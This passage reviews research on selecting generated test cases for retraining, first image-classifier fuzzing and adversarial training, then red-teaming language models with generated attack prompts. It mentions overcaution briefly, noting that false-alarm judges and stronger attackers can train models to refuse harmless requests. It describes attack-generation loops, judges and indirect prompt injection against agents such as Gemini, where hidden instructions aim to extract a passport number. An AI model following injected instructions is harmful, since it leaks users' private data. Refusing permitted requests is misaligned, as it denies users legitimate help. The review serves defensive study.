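About 14 points of Clover's average lead over random selection from other methods' pools came from its test cases, and about 6 came from selecting them by CC.

However, the suites behind this split differed in size. The averages for the other methods' pools cover suites of 1,000 to 20,000 test cases (mean about 7,300), while the average for Clover's own pools covers suites of 1,000 to 6,000 (mean 3,250). Larger suites usually give larger gains, so matching the sizes would probably increase the share due to generation.

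The perturbation limit affects the split in the other direction. Clover could change each pixel by up to 0.05 on all four networks. The PGD images in the attack pool had the same limit on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, but a limit of only 0.017 on the two CIFAR data sets. The next table compares the gains from two suites of 6,000 test cases chosen by CC, one from the FGSM and PGD pool and the other from five hours of Clover's fuzzing.

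| Data set | Largest change in attack pool | Gain from attack pool | Gain from Clover's pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.05 | 81.0 | 83.8 |
| SVHN | 0.05 | 49.2 | 50.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.017 | 56.4 | 81.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.017 | 31.2 | 63.0 |

When the limits were equal, Clover's own test cases gained at most 2.8 points more than plain attack images chosen by the same rule, but when Clover had the larger limit, its lead was 25 to 32 points. Reducing Clover's limit to 0.01 cut its gain by 46% to 51%, which would lower its 81.2-point gain on CIFAR-10 to between 40 and 44 points. That is less than the attack images gained, although PGD's limit was slightly larger, at 0.017.

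Much of Clover's apparent advantage in generation may therefore come from being allowed to make larger changes to the seeds. Larger changes can't explain all of it, because the averages also include pools from ADAPT and RobOT, whose test cases were on average at least as far from their seeds as Clover's. But the case for using a more elaborate search instead of FGSM or PGD is weak. Running Clover on the CIFAR networks with a limit of 0.017, or making a new PGD pool with a limit of 0.05, would show how much the search contributes.

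### Attacking part of each batch

Researchers who work on adversarial training have compared subsets with the full data more directly.

One way to reduce computation is to keep every image in the training data but attack only some of them. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes full and selective adversarial training in terms of a minibatch B, the small group of images used for one update of the weights. In selective training, the program chooses a subset A of B, makes PGD examples from the images in A, and trains on those together with the unaltered images in the rest of B. In full adversarial training, A is the whole of B.

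If A is a quarter of the batch and PGD takes seven steps, the average number of gradient calculations per image falls from 8 to 2.75, so training needs about a third of the computation, plus some extra time to choose A.

*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) tests this on MNIST with two selection rules. The margin rule selects the images closest to a decision boundary for attack. The gradient-matching rule selects images whose combined effect on the weights resembles that of the whole batch. The table gives accuracy in percent on clean images and under forty-step PGD.

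| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 98.98 | 0.00 |
| Random quarter attacked | 97.37 | 88.98 |
| Quarter chosen by gradient matching | 98.26 | 90.77 |
| Quarter chosen by margin | 98.11 | 91.25 |
| All images attacked | 97.78 | 91.14 |

Attacking a quarter of each batch cut computation by a factor of about three compared with full adversarial training. The margin rule did this without losing robust accuracy. It scored 0.11 points higher than full adversarial training, a difference of 11 of MNIST's 10,000 test images, so the two methods are effectively equal. Both selection rules also kept clean accuracy slightly higher than full adversarial training did.

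The random quarter did surprisingly well, finishing only 2.16 points behind the full version. If the program draws a new quarter for each batch, only about 0.3% of the images would never be attacked over 20 epochs. A suite chosen once for retraining lacks this advantage, because the images left out at the start are never used. MNIST is also an easy data set, and the differences between rules could be larger on photographs.

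*Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) instead chooses the images in advance. It attacks every training image once with a simple attack to find the images most prone to misclassification, then uses adversarial training on only this subset and ordinary training on the rest. The network became about as robust as with full adversarial training, and training was 2 to 3.5 times faster.

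Here, attacking every image once is a way to select which images to use. This resembles a fuzzer that saves only failures, except that the network later trains on new attacks on the selected images instead of the original attacks. The first attack must not be too strong. The MNIST network trained without attacks had 0% accuracy under forty-step PGD, so an attack of that strength would have marked every image as vulnerable and given no basis for selection.

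### Coresets for adversarial training

A coreset is a small subset of the training data chosen to have nearly the same effect on training as the full set. Many methods choose it by comparing the gradients of the loss with respect to the network's weights. Suppose a network with two weights is trained on four images, whose gradients are (2, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). These add to (4, 2). The first and third images, each counted twice, give the same total, so training on these two would move the weights in the same direction as training on all four. Real coresets only approximate the total, and a greedy algorithm usually picks the images one at a time.

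*ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) adapted these methods to adversarial training. Because the network will train on attacked versions of the images, the gradients to match are those of the attacked versions, not the originals. According to Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the worst-case loss around an image is the ordinary gradient computed at the altered version with the highest loss. The program therefore has to attack the training images before the existing greedy algorithms can choose among them.

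This is awkward, since the coreset was supposed to avoid attacking the whole data set. *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (2022) reduces the number of attacks by choosing a new coreset only every few epochs. For example, training on a coreset of 30% of 50,000 images takes 15,000 attacks per epoch. Choosing a new coreset every 20 epochs adds 50,000 attacks each time, or an average of 2,500 per epoch, which brings the total to 17,500 per epoch. Choosing one every epoch would bring it to 65,000, more than full adversarial training needs.

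The coreset also becomes outdated between selections because the gradients change as the network learns. The problem is worse for a test suite, because the engineer chooses it once, using the original network, and then trains on it for up to 40 epochs.

### Leaving images out of training

Data pruning removes images from the training set, which avoids both the attacks and the weight updates for those images. In *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning*, Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested random pruning on CIFAR-10. Dropping 40% of the images lowered accuracy against the strongest attacks by 8%. Dropping 80% lowered it by 14% and made training three times faster. In some other settings, pruning improved robust accuracy, and it generally made adversarial training converge more reliably.

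A better choice of images may avoid the loss of accuracy. The pruning methods in *Less is More* made adversarial training up to 3.44 times faster on CIFAR-10 and 2.02 times faster on CIFAR-100, with robust and clean accuracy that could match or exceed that of training on all the data. Combining pruning with other ways of speeding up the attacks made training on CIFAR-10 more than five times faster.

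These results support selection more directly than the fuzzing experiments do, because the comparison is with the full training set. They don't show that a suite of fuzzed images can replace adversarial training, since a pruned training run still makes new attacks on the remaining images in every epoch.

### Keeping easy or hard images

Researchers disagree about which images to keep. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) defines hard images as those a network misclassifies most often during the first 90 epochs. One experiment used 5,000 hard and 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images. Including the hard images in adversarial training reduced robust accuracy on the test set, while removing them increased it.

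A subset beat the full set here, but hard images made up half of the full set. The 5,000 hardest images would be only a tenth of the complete CIFAR-10 training data, so removing them should matter less there. The time saved was also modest. Training on all 10,000 images for 200 epochs took two hours, and dropping the hard images after epoch 100 cut this to an hour and a half.

Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, also keep the easy images. Their method, EasyCore, computes the size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels, averages it over training, and keeps the images with the lowest averages. A large gradient means that a small change to the image can raise the loss sharply, which makes the network more vulnerable there. Networks trained on EasyCore's subsets had up to 7% higher robust accuracy than those trained on other subsets after standard training,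 and up to 5% higher after TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and altered images. These gains are over other subsets, not over the full data.

EasyCore's results fit the seed experiments of Zhi and colleagues, in which choosing the images with the largest loss gradients did worse than choosing at random. They are harder to reconcile with selective adversarial training, which concentrates on vulnerable images. However, selective training keeps the easy images and stops attacking them, while EasyCore removes the hard ones. Attacks may help most on images that are vulnerable but still learnable, while the hardest images, such as blurred or mislabelled ones, may do harm. A study could test this by sorting images into several levels of difficulty and attacking one level at a time.

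The benefit of removing hard images may also depend on the amount of data. Many of the most robust networks are trained on millions of generated images as well as the originals. *PUMA* (2024) found that in this setting, removing hard images reduced clean accuracy and no longer improved robustness. This is likely because hard images worsen the overfitting that tends to occur late in adversarial training on a small data set, and millions of extra images already reduce that overfitting. With so many images, it is also impractical to count the network's mistakes on each one during training.

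This gives no simple rule for selecting from a fuzzing suite. Clover prioritizes test cases that the network confidently gets wrong, but a confident mistake on an altered image doesn't mean the original image is hard. An engineer could combine the two ideas by removing seeds that the network kept misclassifying during its original training, then selecting by CC from the test cases of the remaining seeds.

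### Five hours of fuzzing or adversarial training

The missing comparison between Clover and adversarial training from scratch matters for time as well as robustness. In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues fuzzed for five hours before retraining, even though the suite was small.

The training times in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* allow a rough estimate of how much adversarial training would fit in those five hours. In the experiment with 10,000 images, an epoch took 36 seconds, so an epoch on 50,000 images would take about three minutes at the same rate. A second experiment, with 20,000 images, was much slower, and at its rate an epoch on 50,000 would take about 15 minutes. Five hours would therefore allow roughly 20 to 100 epochs, or 1 to 5 million attacked images, compared with the 144,247 that Clover saved on CIFAR-10 in the same time.

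This is only an estimate, because the networks and computers may have been very different. Clover might also need less time, since half an hour of fuzzing was enough for its smaller suites. To find out whether selection saves anything, someone would have to start both methods from the same untrained ResNet-20, give them the same number of hours, and count the original training and the fuzzing in Clover's hours.

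## Choosing generated attack prompts for retraining language models

Developers of chatbots use much the same loop. They generate prompts that lead a language model to give a harmful answer, then train it to answer those prompts safely. The seeds are existing prompts or topics such as fraud, and a second model rewrites them. A third model, called the judge, labels each answer as a failure or not. The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that lead to a failure.

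An altered image can inherit its seed's label because the perturbation limit keeps the change small. Text has no such limit, since one extra word can reverse the meaning of a request and a complete rewrite can preserve it. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, instead reward their attacker model when a classifier puts the rewrite in the same category as the seed, harmful or harmless. The check is loose, since a request about a different crime would also pass. When they trained an attacker against a model that never changed, the share of rewrites that passed fell to about 60%.

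Retraining also needs a good answer to each prompt, because a class label isn't enough. A model that refused every request would resist every attack but be useless, so researchers also measure how helpful the retrained model remains.

### Rainbow Teaming's archive

Two systems from Meta, built in 2023 and 2024 for models that are now several generations old, established the approach. In the later one, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, made variety part of the search. Their archive is a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles, such as role play. Each of its 100 cells holds one prompt. The search repeats four steps:

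1. It picks a prompt from the archive at random, and a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose prompts are still weak.
2. A model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk category and attack style.
3. If the wording is too close to the original, the search discards the rewrite.
4. The target model answers the rewrite. A judge compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell, and the prompt that led to the more harmful answer takes the cell.

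The grid stops one successful combination from dominating the pool, but the same wording can still work in many cells. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed step 3, attack success rose from 92% to 99%, and overlap in wording, scored from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

The retraining experiment used 15 archives of attack prompts built against Llama 2-chat 7B, a small open model. The model was retrained on the 1,200 prompts from 12 archives, paired with refusals written by a larger model, and the other 300 prompts were kept for testing.

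| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, held-out prompts, GPT-4 as judge (%) | 92 | 0.3 |
| Attack success, held-out prompts, Llama Guard as judge (%) | 95 | 0.7 |
| Attack success, new search against the current model (%) | 92 | 39 |
| Helpfulness score (0 to 1) | 0.518 | 0.513 |
| School mathematics questions correct (%) | 22.4 | 21.9 |

The held-out prompts came from searches against the old model, so they have the weakness of any fixed attack set. The problem looked solved on that set, but a new search against the retrained model filled 39% of its archive with successful attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds to lower this figure but didn't run them.

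They also argue that safety training needs a diverse set of prompts, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) repeats this claim. The retraining experiment didn't test it, because it used only one kind of archive. Retraining a second model on 1,200 prompts from searches without step 3 would have provided a comparison.

### MART's four rounds

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had already repeated the loop. They started with about 2,400 handwritten prompts, 1,700 of them for training, and used the same 65-billion-parameter model as both attacker and target. In each round, the attacker wrote new prompts similar to those that had worked in the previous round. Two reward models then scored the target's answers for safety and helpfulness.

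If an answer is unsafe, its prompt goes into the attacker's training data. If an answer scores high enough on both measures, the prompt and answer go into the target's training data. MART's target therefore learns mainly from attacks that it has already handled well, whereas the suite in the image experiments consists of failures. In the last round, however, Ge and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt, so a prompt that had drawn a bad answer could still supply a good one.

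The table gives the share of unsafe answers in percent, according to the safety reward model.

| Prompts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out handwritten prompts | 31.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| New prompts from the attacker | – | 29.7 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 10.2 |

By round 2, the success rate of handwritten prompts had fallen by two-thirds, but the attacker's new prompts were working slightly more often than in round 1. Only the later rounds reduced both rates. Repeated rounds seem worthwhile, although the late fall could also mean that the attacker was finding fewer new kinds of attack. Between the first and fourth rounds, helpfulness fell by 3% to 4% on the researchers' own questions and barely changed on a public test.

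Human raters judged 17.2% of answers unsafe before retraining and 8.0% after, a reduction of 54%, compared with 85% by the reward model's scores. The reward model overestimated the share of unsafe answers from the original target and underestimated it for the retrained one. Its scores also determined which answers were used for training, so the target may have learned to write answers that this particular model scores highly.

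### How judges go wrong

A judge's mistakes affect both the choice of prompts and the measured gain. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and found only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance, on average, on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers.

The figures would be better for a random sample of answers, because the study left out the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. But a retraining loop saves the flagged answers, so those are the ones that matter for the suite. A false alarm adds an example that trains the model to refuse a request it had handled acceptably, which could make it overcautious.

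False alarms can also change which attack looks strongest. One method in the study tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, which gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm. It had the highest success rate in one comparison, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes. Collecting several flagged answers per request did help, since at least one was then more likely to be harmful. A suite of 1,200 prompts is also small enough for people to read in full.

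Judges also miss real failures. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of answers could raise the share of harmful ones a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Some attacks altered the answers so that certain judges passed every harmful one. Retraining changes a model's style as well as its behaviour, so a lower attack success rate may partly reflect answers that are harder for the judge to assess.

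### Retraining Gemini against prompt injection

Many recent models also act as agents that read email or web pages and use other software. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's request. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind retrained Gemini against such attacks.

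The researchers wrote conversations covering a wide range of tools and kinds of private data. Three automatic attack methods then supplied starting points for a generator, which produced thousands of successful injections. For each injection, the researchers generated answers with an added warning against revealing private data. They kept only the answers in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user had asked.

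They separated the training and test data by tool, conversation and private information, much as an engineer should divide image seeds before fuzzing. For example, the training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of new attacks built against each model to steal a passport number.

| Tool and attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5, retrained |
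|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 |
| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 |
| Calendar, TAP | 100 | 94.6 |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6 | 0 |

The average attack success rate fell from 89.4% to 42.1%. Beam Search, which produces random-looking text, almost stopped working, while TAP and Actor Critic, which produce ordinary sentences, remained much more effective. On a fixed set of 1,799 prompts containing old attacks, success fell from 92% to 18%. The researchers write that without new attacks they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

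Even the new attacks used the three methods that had helped generate the training data, so the results are weak evidence about unfamiliar methods. Gemini 2.5 also differs from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of retraining. The researchers saw no unacceptable loss of general ability, and the retrained model matched other leading models on a public ranking.

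Adding the warning to the retrained model's prompt cut TAP's success on the calendar task from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had already limited TAP's success to 10.8% on the older model, so most of the protection in this case came from the warning. The warning may not be practical in a real product, where users sometimes want an agent to share private information.

OpenAI uses a similar loop for the agent in its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). The attacker can test an injection on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's reasoning and revise the injection before submitting it. OpenAI then retrains the agent, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed. It released a retrained version to all Atlas users but did not publish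 success rates, the number of training prompts or a comparison with another selection rule. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

A fixed set of attacks becomes outdated as the model improves. Liu and colleagues built Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender and learns from both roles throughout training. It starts from 26,000 seed prompts, half of them harmless, so the defender can't win by refusing everything. They compared it with training the defender alone on fixed attacks. Both versions also trained on ordinary conversation. The table gives results in percent for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model.

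| Test | Original | Fixed attacks | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| Attack success, WildGuardTest | 16.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| Attack success, HarmBench | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Attack success, DAN | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 95.6 | 96.9 | 96.3 |

Self-RedTeam did better on three of the four attack tests without refusing many more harmless requests. Part of the advantage could come from the additional training examples, about 50% more, that the model got by playing both roles.

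All of these tests use fixed prompts. Liu and colleagues also ran three methods that adapt their attacks to the retrained model. The success rate of one, PAIR, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, but X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. They compared these results only with the original model, so it isn't clear whether Self-RedTeam would still have an advantage over training on fixed attacks when tested against adaptive ones.

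Training against a stronger attacker can make a defender more robust, but the defender may also answer fewer harmless requests. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter defender against either a 7-billion- or a 14-billion-parameter attacker. With the larger attacker, the attack success rate was 21.2% rather than 31.7% on WildJailbreak, and 4.7% rather than 8.1% on HarmBench. But the defender answered 88.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, compared with 95.6% with the smaller attacker, so some of the extra safety may come from refusing more often.

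*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examines how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides use more computation. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures the defender's side for models that detect spam, a task with fixed labels and therefore no need for a judge. It counts all the computation used to find attacks and retrain the model until the attack success rate stays at or below 10%. Training against GCG, an attack guided by gradients, reached that target, but training against random strings of text did not at any model size.

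More computation therefore couldn't make up for a weak attack. But the test also used GCG, with 128 search steps instead of the 8 to 64 in training, which favors the defender trained on GCG.

### Attackers that repeat themselves

Diverse seeds don't guarantee diverse attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed model, 86.3% of its prompts used the same tactic, even though the seeds covered many subjects. In Self-RedTeam, where the defender kept changing, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the prompts.

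A changing defender may only delay this narrowing. Tava (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together in three runs for *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. Tava converted each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the average distance between attacks on the same subject. By this measure, the attackers kept only 61% to 63% of their original variety after 24 updates, while their success rate rose.

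The follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), suggests that the reward reduces the attacker's variety. The attacker earns reward only for successful attacks, which are more alike than the full set, so each update makes similar attacks more likely. After 12 updates, the attacker had kept 49.6% of its variety against a fixed defender and 89.1% against a changing one. Each figure comes from a single run, so the gap could partly be due to chance. In all three earlier runs with a changing defender, the share of variety kept had dropped below 75% at least once by update 12.

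Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the same narrowing and suspect it is why their defender remained weak on DAN, a collection of unfamiliar attacks, 24.0% of which still succeeded. They suggest rewarding new strategies or adding attacks from other sources, but tested neither.

### Choosing from a pool of attack prompts

Selection can matter a lot in practice. In Tava's runs, the defender trained on no more than about 12% of the successful attacks. Each run generated 36,864 attacks, of which between about 6,400 and 12,300 succeeded. The defender trained on at most 64 of these per update, or 768 over 12 updates.

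Ge and colleagues came closest to testing selection rules when they varied MART's score thresholds. Minimum scores of 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness gave the best results. Looser thresholds supplied more training data but didn't always produce a better model, and the differences were small. Since the thresholds changed both the number of examples and the quality of the answers, the experiment can't show which prompts are most useful.

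None of these studies compares a selected suite with the whole pool or with a random suite of the same size from that pool. None varies the number of seeds while keeping the number of attack prompts constant. OpenAI's preference for attacks that currently succeed is sensible, but it doesn't determine which of thousands of successful attacks to use. Random selection would be an easy baseline to add.
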